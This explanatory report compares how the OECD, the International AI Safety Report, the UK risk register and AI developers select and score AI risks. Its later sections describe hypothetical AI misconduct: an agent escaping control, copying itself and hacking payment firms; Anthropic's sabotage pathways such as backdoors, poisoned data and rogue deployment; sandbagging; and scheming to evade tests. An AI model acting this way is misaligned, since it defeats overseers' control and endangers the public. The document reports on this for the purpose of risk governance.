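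The OECD (2024) summary of a meeting that June records that some members of the expert group had asked for more work on the concentration of power among companies and countries, especially over computing power. One member proposed "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities advance dramatically and little else changes. The eight variants are close to that proposal, but none deals with who holds power.

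There is a good case for leaving these factors out. If the team had given misuse, concentration, adoption and state conduct just two settings each, four trajectories would have become 4 × 2⁴ = 64 combinations, and the team would have had to judge which were coherent and discard most of them. Pace is also easier to check, because researchers can measure what AI does in 2028 and compare it with the four descriptions. The stated aim of *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* is to provide a baseline for analysing future developments and their impacts. A labour ministry and a cybersecurity agency can begin with the same account of the technology and add their own concerns.

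Other organisations include more factors in their scenarios. The four futures in the World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs by 2030* (2026) combine AI progress with workforce readiness. The five in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also cover geopolitics, security and the social contract. The additional factors make these scenarios more immediately useful for policy, but also make it harder to tell which assumption led to a result.

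The OECD's choice works well as long as somebody adds the missing parts. Without them, busy readers may treat pace as a measure of harm and assume that the stalled trajectory is benign and the accelerated one is the worst. A stall could also be quite bad, because organisations keep adopting AI in that trajectory. By 2030, banks and hospitals might rely heavily on systems that still invent facts, and fraudsters would have had five more years to learn how to use them.

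### Who gave the Safety Report its mandate?

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) trace the mandate for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The governments there wanted a shared scientific account of what general-purpose AI can do and how dangerous it is. The report is in its second edition; the first came out in January 2025.

Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one representative. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* names Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, CSIRO, as Australia's representative. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, where companies develop most frontier models.

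The panel gives only technical feedback. More than 30 writers, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, prepare the text, and outside specialists review early drafts. The panel then comments on a combined draft, as do a group of senior scientific advisers and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers have full discretion over which comments to accept, so a government's nominee can argue against a passage but can't veto it.

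The International AI Safety Report also makes no specific policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for countries with very different policies to support it. But evidence is hard to separate from advice, and the report does give some general advice about how to make policy. In the section on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues call contingency planning across several scenarios "essential" and say that regulators will need to consider frameworks that can cope with rapid change.

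### Why the 2026 edition covers fewer risks

The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. After what Bengio describes as extensive consultation, the writers limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier. They argue that a careful review of the evidence is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel, can cover AI's wider effects.

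The original mandate didn't require this choice. The 2023 summit declaration highlighted particular risks at the frontier, but also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The previous year's International AI Safety Report covered more of these effects.

They sort the remaining risks into three categories, according to how the harm comes about:

- Malicious use covers crime and abuse with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
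- Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks cover disruption of the labour market and threats to human autonomy, such as people losing the habit of thinking critically.

"Systemic" harm here means harm that results from widespread use of AI across society. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic" differently.

The International AI Safety Report says that its risk categories overlap and aren't exhaustive, and that including a risk doesn't imply it is likely or severe. Even so, its new frontier boundary is hard to apply consistently. The report excludes copyright but still covers fake sexual images, although people can make them with cheap, widely available tools and the harm is well documented. Both involve general-purpose AI, and the frontier rule doesn't clearly explain why only one qualifies.

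In a foreword to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists concentration of power among the report's subjects, but the chapter on risks has no separate section on it. A government that combined this chapter with the OECD's trajectories would still lack a scenario built around concentration of power.

### What the Safety Report did with the trajectories

The OECD worked with the Safety Report team to include the OECD's four trajectories in the section on capabilities by 2030. The shortened version gives each one a description, a technical path and a historical comparison. It compares stalled progress to the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960, and slower progress to the discovery of antibiotics after the easy ones had been found. It compares continued progress to the steady doubling of computing power on chips, and acceleration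 to DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster as new methods arrived.

The shorter version leaves out the indicator scores and the eight variants. It also drops public opinion and deliberate policy from the explanations of why progress might speed up or slow down, while keeping investment, energy, data and technical breakthroughs. This suits a document that avoids recommending policy, but it makes the pace of AI seem less open to government influence.

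In the same section, the International AI Safety Report projects that on current trends AI will complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030, while the OECD's continued-progress trajectory describes tasks lasting a month. Most of the gap comes from the required success rate, which is 80% in the report's projection and 50% in the OECD's. GPT-5 could handle tasks about eight times longer at a 50% success rate than at 80%, and dividing the OECD's 24 days by eight gives three days.

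The chapter on risks is organized by type of harm rather than by the four trajectories. An official who wants to plan for cyberattacks if AI progress stalls has to combine it with the chapter on trajectories.

### Disagreement among the Safety Report's experts

The International AI Safety Report usually describes competing views. On employment, for example, it reports that some economists expect new jobs to replace lost ones, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. It also states that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor or supporting government.

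In a few places they give numbers that show the size of a disagreement. They cite a pilot study that asked whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20%, and skilled general forecasters gave it 8%. The OECD's accelerated trajectory describes a level of ability in 2030 that AI could also reach in other ways, so neither figure is the probability of that trajectory.

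The International AI Safety Report says there is little expert consensus about which trajectory is most likely. That is compatible with the OECD's interviews, since people can disagree about whether progress will slow or continue. But the OECD's experts mostly expected something in the middle of the range, and an official who reads only the Safety Report's summary of the trajectories won't learn that.

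## How does AI enter a national risk register?

The OECD and the International AI Safety Report describe what AI might do and leave governments to decide what to prepare for. In the UK, emergency planners work from the National Risk Register and the classified assessment behind it, the National Security Risk Assessment. Each risk in the assessment is assigned to a government department, which must plan for it. The 2026 register includes AI mainly as something that makes other emergencies, especially cyberattacks, worse. It doesn't seem to have an entry for an AI system that escapes human control.

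### How a risk gets an entry

Officials start by asking experts inside and outside government which risks to consider. The department that deals with the subject day to day then takes responsibility for each risk, as the Cabinet Office explains in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). With expert advice, the department chooses a reasonable worst-case scenario and estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Independently chaired panels of scientists and technical specialists review the work.

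If the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had to write an entry for loss of control, its scenario might begin with an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The agent escapes from a company's test system, copies itself onto rented servers and breaks into several payment firms, and most shops can't take cards for a week. The department would have to score this scenario on the same scales as a flood or a bomb.

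The UK government uses these scales in 2026:

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

Each boundary on the likelihood scale is five times the one below it, so the scale can cover both very rare and fairly common events. But the bands are coarse, so a 6% chance gets the same score as a 24% chance. The verbal labels can also confuse readers. The UK government calls 5–25% "High" when it discusses pandemics, while a trade press report, Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, describes the same band as "highly unlikely". Both descriptions make some sense, because an event with a 10% chance probably won't happen but is near the top of a scale that starts below 0.2%.

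The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, written for the 2023 edition, defines the percentage as the chance that the worst-case scenario happens at least once in the assessment period. In the example above, an escaped agent that crashed one company's website would not count as that scenario.

To assess impact, officials consider human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The score depends mainly on the most severe consequences, so an attack that killed nobody could still score highly if it stopped payments across the country.

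Because that period is two years for malicious acts and five for everything else, the likelihood scores are harder to compare than they look. If a threat stays constant, a probability *p* over two years becomes

1 − (1 − *p*)^(5/2)

over five years. A 5% chance becomes about 12%, and a 25% chance becomes about 51%. A cyberattack that scores 4 is therefore more likely, over the same period, than many accidents that score 4.

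Loss of control doesn't clearly belong to either group. Nobody in the payments example intends any harm, which suggests that the department should use the five-year period. But officials chose the shorter period for threats that change quickly, and AI changes at least as quickly.

The test for inclusion is national impact, which is a matter of judgement. For the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office defined this as a substantial impact on safety, security or critical systems, with no minimum number of deaths or probability. A low probability doesn't exclude a risk. For example, the register includes a national power outage, which the government considers unlikely but catastrophic.

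### AI as a chronic risk

The 2025 register treated AI as a chronic risk, so the main assessment of AI was in the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published that July. There, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science cover 26 long-running pressures, from climate change to skills shortages. They don't use the register's scoring method, because they think probability-based assessments work less well for problems that last for years and affect many systems. Instead, they review the evidence, draw on existing government scenarios and workshops about the future, and map how the risks affect one another.

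The four-page AI assessment focuses on frontier AI. Officials discuss biased decisions, corrupted training data, privacy, copyright, fraud, child sexual abuse material, job losses and lower tax revenue. They expect that easier access to AI could help less skilled attackers, and that an arms race could make international agreement harder. They also connect AI to two kinds of acute risk, since it might help someone design a biological weapon and might make cyberattacks more sophisticated.

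Those four pages do not cover loss of control. The closest they come is a remark that AI may advance faster than safety measures. A planner preparing for an AI agent running on hundreds of stolen accounts would find no scenario to work from.

AI is one of the fastest-changing subjects in the system, but its main assessment is in the document that officials update less often. The UK government calls this document a snapshot and plans a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029. Officials reassess acute risks continually and have already published a new register since the snapshot came out.

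Each update of the national assessment or the register provides a partial remedy, because the owner of each acute risk must then show how chronic risks, including AI, affect it. The owner of the entry on attacks against water companies, for example, has to consider hackers who use AI. This works well when AI makes a listed emergency worse, but less well when the AI system is itself the source of the emergency, because there may be no suitable entry to update.

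### The minister's answer

On 20 February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered five days later without saying yes or no. He said that the government keeps all its entries under review and had already dealt with AI as a chronic risk (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

Jarvis added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which covers the full range of AI risks to the UK and does include loss-of-control scenarios. So by February the government had considered loss of control specific enough to write scenarios about. He didn't describe those scenarios, give their scores, or say whether they bring the same planning duties as an entry in the National Security Risk Assessment.

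### The seven new risks of 2026

The government published the new register on 14 July 2026, adding seven risks. The Cabinet Office's press release, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), links three of them directly to the spread of more sophisticated AI. The accompanying guide connects others to AI more loosely.

| New risk | Connection with AI in the official account |
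|---|---|
| Cyberattack on data infrastructure | AI makes attacks faster and easier to launch |
| Cyberattack on water infrastructure | AI makes attacks faster and easier to launch |
| Cyberattack on police systems | AI makes attacks faster and easier to launch |
| Disruption to data infrastructure | Advances in technology and AI increase reliance on vulnerable systems |
| Digital resilience failure | The same reliance; based on lessons from the global IT outage of July 2024 |
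| Interference in democracy | No direct link, though officials warn elsewhere about AI deepfakes |
| Accidental damage to the gas transmission network | None |

The official descriptions differ slightly. The Cabinet Office lists an attack on police systems, while the guide lists significant disruption to the criminal justice system. These appear to be the same entry, because counting them separately would bring the total to eight.

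In the water scenario, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, an attacker gets into the systems that run a water company's equipment and installs destructive software. The company can no longer monitor or control the equipment, and recovery may take several months. In the data scenario, the attacker hits one or more large data centres and steals customers' information. These two scenarios and the police scenario each have a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact. For the data centre attack, moderate means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 other casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

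In all three cyberattack scenarios, a malicious actor uses AI as a tool, and none of the scenarios requires a model to do anything its user didn't want. The other four additions aren't about loss of control either.

The 2026 register probably has no separate loss-of-control entry, since Jarvis described AI in the 2025 edition only as a chronic risk and none of the seven additions changed that. Officials could have widened an older entry to include loss of control, or put it only in the classified assessment, as they do with some highly sensitive subjects.

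### What the acute or chronic label changes

The biggest difference is who has to act. The owner of an acute risk must make sure that response and recovery plans exist. A June debate republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2026) includes the example of a national power cut. The energy department leads on that risk from assessment to recovery, while the Cabinet Office has an explicit leadership role in crises that affect the whole system. For catastrophic risks, officials have also mapped the main knock-on effects so that other departments know their roles.

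The AI pages of the *Chronic Risks Analysis* don't name a department to take charge in an emergency. Officials list examples of existing work, such as the AI Security Institute's tests of advanced models, but caution that the mitigations in the document may not be current government policy. The science department seems the natural owner, given its separate register, but in the payments example it would be dealing with a cyberattack, a banking failure and possibly a foreign company's model. Somebody would need to decide in advance whether the science department, the Treasury or the Cabinet Office was in charge.

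The label also affects how detailed the plans are. In its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government describes response plans that set out when the Cabinet Office should take over, how the teams would then be organised and what data they would need. A useful plan for an escaped agent might have the Cabinet Office take over once the agent had entered a certain number of organisations, or once there was evidence that its developer could no longer switch it off. Officials can't sensibly set such a trigger for "the impact of AI" over 20 years.

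Exercises also need a specific event. Ministers and hundreds of officials are likely to take part in a large home defence exercise in 2027, which will test how the government handles hybrid attacks (a mixture of methods such as sabotage and cyberattacks). The scenario is classified and may include an AI incident. For chronic risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* instead recommends a workshop. Participants combine several risks, write a short story about their own organisation, follow the consequences for up to 20 years and choose three priorities. In the document's example, companies face AI-designed ransomware without enough skilled staff to defend themselves. Such a workshop could help a company decide whom to train, but it won't test whether officials can reach the right person at a cloud provider in the middle of the night.

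Local planners also work from the national list. England has 38 local resilience forums, in which emergency services, councils and health providers prepare together for emergencies. Each forum writes its own risk register. The guide's examples of local priorities include cybersecurity for local services in Gloucestershire and digital resilience in Nottinghamshire, but not AI. The examples are only a selection, and a forum may reasonably consider a rogue model a national problem, though hospitals and councils in its area would still have to cope with the results.

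The national register also guides assessments of how well the health service is prepared for emergencies, according to NHS England's board paper *Risk management*. In March 2026 the board asked how the national priorities matched NHS England's own risk registers, because cyber risk was on its strategic register but pandemic risk was not. Being on the national register evidently doesn't guarantee that a risk gets attention at every level.

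### Does loss of control need its own entry?

The government has a reasonable argument for not giving AI a separate entry in the register. It prepares for the consequences that many emergencies share, whatever caused them. A hospital that loses its water supply needs water tankers whether the cause was a burst main, a criminal or an AI agent. A separate entry for every possible cause would make the register much longer but improve preparedness little.

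But a plan for water shortages covers only part of the response. Officials also have to stop the event, and how they do that depends on its cause. Police can arrest a criminal gang or seize its servers. To stop an agent that keeps copying itself, officials might need the developer to identify the copies and several cloud companies, some of them abroad, to shut down the machines running them within hours.

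The government can also add an acute entry related to a risk it has labelled chronic. The register has separate entries for heatwaves and floods although climate change is a chronic risk, and it treats outbreaks of infectious disease as acute although antimicrobial resistance is chronic. The government could treat AI the same way, covering slow effects on jobs and public trust in the document on chronic risks and a sudden loss-of-control incident in the register.

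Uncertainty is a more serious difficulty, since nobody has a long record of loss-of-control incidents from which to estimate a probability. But the register already includes very uncertain risks. For a widespread digital outage, Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood from 1% to more than 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. Officials could publish a similarly wide range for loss of control, and departments could still use it to judge roughly how much preparation was worthwhile.

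By October 2026, the government was treating loss of control much more like an acute risk. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government thought these incidents could develop faster and spread more widely than other major incidents. It also said it would explore changes to a cybersecurity bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including loss of control. These are preparations for a sudden emergency, but the announcement didn't include a new register entry.

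In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK has not defined which AI harms are acceptable or set thresholds for the risks, and that the government lacks powers to restrict or halt the deployment of a model. Even with the payments scenario in the register, a department could own, score and rehearse it and still be unable to order the developer to stop deploying the model.

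### Other countries

The United States has given AI a more prominent place, but in a different kind of assessment. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. A 2024 assessment for them by the research organisation RAND covered six hazards: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. RAND's researchers thought that AI could worsen several of the other risks and might, at the extreme, leave people unable to control their own future. They were very uncertain about how likely this was.

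Switzerland's approach is closer to the British one. In its 2020 national risk analysis, the Federal Office for Civil Protection assessed 44 hazards and ranked a prolonged electricity shortage among the greatest risks. The analysis included a cyberattack scenario but no separate one for AI. It predates today's AI agents, so it is weak evidence of how Swiss officials would judge them now.

The American assessment covers threats to civilisation over 30 years, so AI is an obvious candidate for its short list. British officials are planning for specific emergencies over two to five years, and have to say what the AI system does and who responds. One British government department has written loss-of-control scenarios and work on the response has started, but the government has not yet shown publicly that the two belong to the same plan.

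## How do AI developers choose which harms to test for?

The largest AI developers list the harms they test for in their published safety frameworks. They mostly look for harms that could kill thousands of people or do comparable damage, that AI would make much easier to cause, and that a test could reveal before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all include biological weapons, but they disagree about cyberattacks, manipulation and models that undermine their own developers.

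### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI divides dangerous capabilities into two groups. It tests its new models for "Tracked Categories" before release and prepares safeguards against them. It studies "Research Categories" but doesn't yet set thresholds for them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version is dated 15 April 2025, a capability belongs in the tracked group if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

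- Plausible: somebody can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the model that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: without frontier AI, people couldn't bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021. An outcome also counts as new if AI makes it possible at a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a less capable attacker.
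- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat, for example by helping an expert develop a pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones.

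This version seems to have remained in force well into 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI applied the framework to Astra, an unreleased model, and said it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had expected in the 2025 text to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it apparently hadn't done so when it assessed Astra.

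*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, calls the 2025 version clearly better than the old one, with a more sensible structure and more attention to misaligned models (models with goals their makers didn't intend) used inside the company. However, it criticizes the safeguards against such models as totally inadequate and faults OpenAI for not saying how confident it must be that a safeguard works. A developer can have precise criteria for choosing risks and still attach vague commitments to them.

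### The removal of persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped measuring persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework and did not make it a Research Category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the new version as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit the criteria, citing the definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems it raises need society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and monitor how people used them after release.

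The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agrees that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but he doesn't see how it could deal with a model that can convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, which was the old framework's Critical threshold.

His example also shows a problem with applying the criteria to a whole topic such as persuasion, because the result depends on which form of it is assessed. Better campaign leaflets don't meet the severity criterion, but a model that could talk engineers into disabling a power grid, or officers into obeying an illegal order, easily could.

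OpenAI also seems to treat indirect harm differently across categories. Self-improvement doesn't kill anyone by itself, but OpenAI tracks it because faster AI research could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", including loss of human control. A similar argument would work for persuasion, since a manipulated election can lead to civil conflict or war. There may be good reasons to think the path from self-improvement to severe harm is shorter or more likely, but OpenAI doesn't give them in the framework.

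Manipulation has since reappeared in a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. The framework has separate entries for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

### Three harms put through the criteria

Developers choosing which harms to test for might consider three cases. In the first, someone with basic training in biology uses a model to produce a known pathogen and releases it in a city. In the second, a political group uses a model to hold private conversations with ten million voters in the month before an election and changes the result. In the third, doctors, officials and managers take advice from the same few models for 15 years, until hardly anyone can tell when the advice is bad.

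OpenAI hasn't published a score for each criterion, but a reasonable reading gives these results:

| Criterion | Biological attack | Mass persuasion | Slow dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Pass | Pass | Pass, though the path is long |
| Measurable | Pass | Partly | Fail |
| Severe | Pass | Fail, unless violence or economic collapse follows | Unclear |
| Net new | Pass | Pass, on scale and cost | Unclear |
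| Instantaneous or irremediable | Pass | Unclear | Fail |

The criteria fit the biological attack almost perfectly. OpenAI can test whether a model supplies critical information at each of five stages, from forming the idea to releasing the pathogen. These tests only approximate what an attacker could achieve, but they are closely related to the danger. The attack counts as net new because of who carries it out. A well-equipped state laboratory could have done the same in 2021, so a government attack with the same pathogen might not count as net new.

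Mass persuasion is harder to classify. Researchers can measure how far a conversation with a model changes people's opinions, but they can't infer from this whether a campaign will change the result of an election, or what the new government will do. A changed result counts as severe under OpenAI's definition only if deaths, injuries or very large losses follow. It is also unclear whether the harm is irremediable, since a court can order a new vote, but the winners may have replaced the judges by then.

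Slowly growing dependence on AI doesn't qualify for testing mainly because OpenAI tests models, and this harm develops in the people who use them. A company could give a model thousands of medical questions before release and still not learn how many doctors will stop checking its answers by 2035. It could survey doctors every year, but by the time the surveys showed a problem, the model would already have been on sale for years.

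The harm could still be large enough. If bad advice cost each of a billion users $30 a year, the total after ten years would be

1,000,000,000 × $30 × 10 = $300 billion

which is enough to meet OpenAI's economic threshold. But no single day would look like a catastrophe, and people could in principle relearn the skills they had lost, so this case would probably fail the requirement for instantaneous or irremediable harm too.

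### How Anthropic ranks threats

Anthropic doesn't use a pass-or-fail list of this kind. It rewrote its policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Under the policy, each report must state the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, and must cover at least the four threats in the February report: known chemical or biological weapons, novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI models, and automated research.

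In the February report, the first criteria are the size and likelihood of the harm. Anthropic also considers whether work on one threat would prepare it for others, and whether a threat would give early warning. Prevention matters more for harms that are likely to arrive without warning, because harms that build up visibly leave more time to respond. Slow dependence would therefore tend to rank low on this criterion as well.

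The company's reasoning about sabotage shows how a ranking can accommodate an indirect harm. Anthropic gives priority to forms of sabotage that could make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely in proportional terms. If the original probability is *p* and the damage is *D*, the extra expected harm is

1.5*pD* − *pD* = 0.5*pD*

If sabotage raises the chance of a catastrophe from 4% to 6%, it increases the expected harm by half. On this reasoning, sabotage ranks close to the catastrophes themselves, although it might involve only falsifying a safety experiment.

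OpenAI's framework puts much the same behaviour in its Research Categories, which include "Undermining Safeguards" and "Sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test). OpenAI says some Research Categories cause no direct risk but could weaken protection against the tracked ones. Anthropic examines sabotage as a danger in its own right, while OpenAI mostly examines it as something that could make other dangers worse. This difference is smaller in practice, because OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches High in any tracked category.

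Ease of testing still influences Anthropic's list. Fast automated progress in energy, robotics or weapons could also threaten international security, but for now the company's tests cover only research on AI itself. Anthropic's reasons are that AI research probably suits the models' current strengths, that it is "more tractable to assess" than other fields, and that faster progress there could quickly bring on all the other threats.

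Anthropic's threshold for automated research is fairly concrete. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities start to advance twice as fast as they otherwise would and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the difference. Suppose developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, a ninefold increase in total. At twice that rate, they would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold increase (9²).

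Anthropic has also changed which attackers it considers. In March 2025, according to Anthropic's history of the policy, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The novel-weapons threshold in version 3.4 covers only chemical and biological weapons and concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and staff with recent PhDs from top programmes. A model could plausibly reach one threshold and not the other, even though both concern weapons that a novice could not develop.

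### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. According to the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company first studies the paths by which a model could cause severe harm in a high-risk field, then works out the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in that harm. If a path to a cyberattack required finding an unknown software flaw, for example, staff would ask how good a model must be at finding flaws to make a real difference. They run early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching the critical level.

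In that version, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from the harms it tracks. Google DeepMind is concerned that somebody could misuse a model to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It had much the same evidence as OpenAI, but decided that this harm could be severe enough to track.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, starts with a list of catastrophic outcomes that the company wants to prevent and works back to threat scenarios that could produce them. One outcome is the complete takeover of a well-protected company's network with no human involvement. Staff and outside experts describe how an attacker might achieve this, identify the steps where AI could help, and test the model on those steps. Meta regards the risk as critical if the model would uniquely enable at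 least one such scenario.

Because of the word "uniquely", Meta's model might not count as critical if another company's freely available model could already do the same. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools of 2021, since a competitor's new model doesn't change what was possible then. Anthropic likewise compares new models with the best ones of 2023 when it assesses novel weapons. However, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to admit the change publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

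OpenAI drew most of its criteria from Meta's, as it acknowledges in a footnote. Meta required an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's plausibility criterion included the need for a scenario that staff could simulate, while OpenAI made measurability a separate criterion.

These are the main differences between the published lists:

| Harm | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Meta, February 2025 |
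|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | No threshold | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models undermining human control | Research only | Yes | Yes, as an exploratory approach | No |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Removed | No threshold | Yes | No |

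All four companies say they want to prevent the most severe harms, but their lists of harms differ, so they probably don't choose them by severity and evidence alone.

### The paths in Anthropic's February 2026 report

The most detailed part of Anthropic's February 2026 report deals with sabotage. Anthropic defines this as an AI model using its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The company examines eight pathways:

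| Pathway | An example |
|---|---|
| Broad underperformance on safety research | A model does slightly worse work on every safety project than it could |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | It alters the results of one important experiment |
| Backdoors in code | It hides a flaw that a later model can use |
| Poisoned training data | It plants examples that give its successor bad goals |
| Escape and independent operation | It copies itself to outside computers |
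| Rogue deployment inside the company | It keeps an unmonitored copy running on Anthropic's machines |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | It weakens a competitor's safety tests |
| Sabotage of government decisions | It gives ministers slanted advice during a crisis |

Most of these scenarios take place at an AI company, and none is set specifically in a hospital, bank or power company. This follows from the definition, which concerns the odds of a global catastrophe. If a model shut down a hospital's systems, people could die, but the incident would fall outside the main list if it didn't change those odds.

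#### Assumptions about the AI and the attackers

Anthropic allows for several causes of sabotage. A model might pursue dangerous goals persistently, pursue them only in some situations, or make an innocent mistake when a lot is at stake. But its assessment concentrates on persistent goals that influence the model across many ordinary uses. This focus affects how much evidence there is likely to be, because persistent goals should leave traces in many conversations, while a rare mistake may leave one or none.

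The assumptions about human attackers are narrower. The company's stronger set of protections, called ASL-3, is meant to stop most criminals and activists from stealing a model. Anthropic excludes three groups from that aim:

- state programmes that specifically target the company
- about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state
- "sophisticated insiders"

Anthropic calls any insider "sophisticated" who has, or can request, access to systems that process the model's parameters, so an average engineer with the right permissions qualifies. Until May 2025, according to Anthropic's version history, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The company then widened the exclusion by amending a footnote.

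Anthropic says it excludes these attacks because defending against them would take more investment in security than it has achieved so far. It doesn't claim that they are implausible. A reader who sees only the list of covered attackers could easily assume that Anthropic considered attacks by the others unlikely.

#### What the company ruled out

Anthropic rejected several possibilities because it thought Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, wasn't capable enough. It judged that the model was far from automating research in key fields and couldn't yet help an already well-resourced team make novel weapons. It also thought the model was very unlikely to be scheming well enough to evade all of the company's tests, because the previous model had been bad at subtle deception and Opus 4.6 didn't seem to be a large advance.

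Part of the argument is about what a model can work out without writing anything down. Without visible reasoning, Opus 4.6 solved about half of the mathematics problems that take a person 3.3 minutes when it saw each problem five times, and about half of those that take 2.4 minutes when it saw each problem once. If a sabotage plan would take a person much longer than that to work out, the model would probably have to write some of it down, where Anthropic's staff or software might notice.

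The list of pathways also affects which strange behaviour gets attention later. Anthropic says that staff are less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to catastrophe. This makes sense for a busy team, but a failure may lack a clear path only because nobody has thought of it yet, so staff may put aside the failures most likely to reveal a missing pathway.

#### What the outside reviewers said

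The research organisation METR reviewed the automated-research section of the report, with access to some non-public material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. In September 2026, Anthropic said that METR's tests of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, were consistent with Anthropic's rating of the automated-research risk as low.

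METR checked the argument about one risk that Anthropic had already chosen. Anthropic's policy encourages this kind of review. It requires an external reviewer to consider whether a Risk Report gives enough information to assess "the identified risks", how good the reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees and what would reduce the risks. Reviewers can also comment on other matters, including missing risks, but the policy doesn't require them to consider whether the company identified the right risks.

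Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had already piloted the sabotage analysis in a report on Anthropic's models as of summer 2025, published with an internal review and an independent one by METR. They judged the risk very low but not fully negligible, the same grade Anthropic gave it in February.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, could have requested an external review for the next full report, in August 2026, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it didn't. He also finds it odd that cyber risks aren't among the core threats. He understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks the company needs to deal with the risk in practice.

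The August report gives his objection some support. According to Axios, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Those incidents changed the rating of one of the main threats, even though cybersecurity had no threat model of its own.

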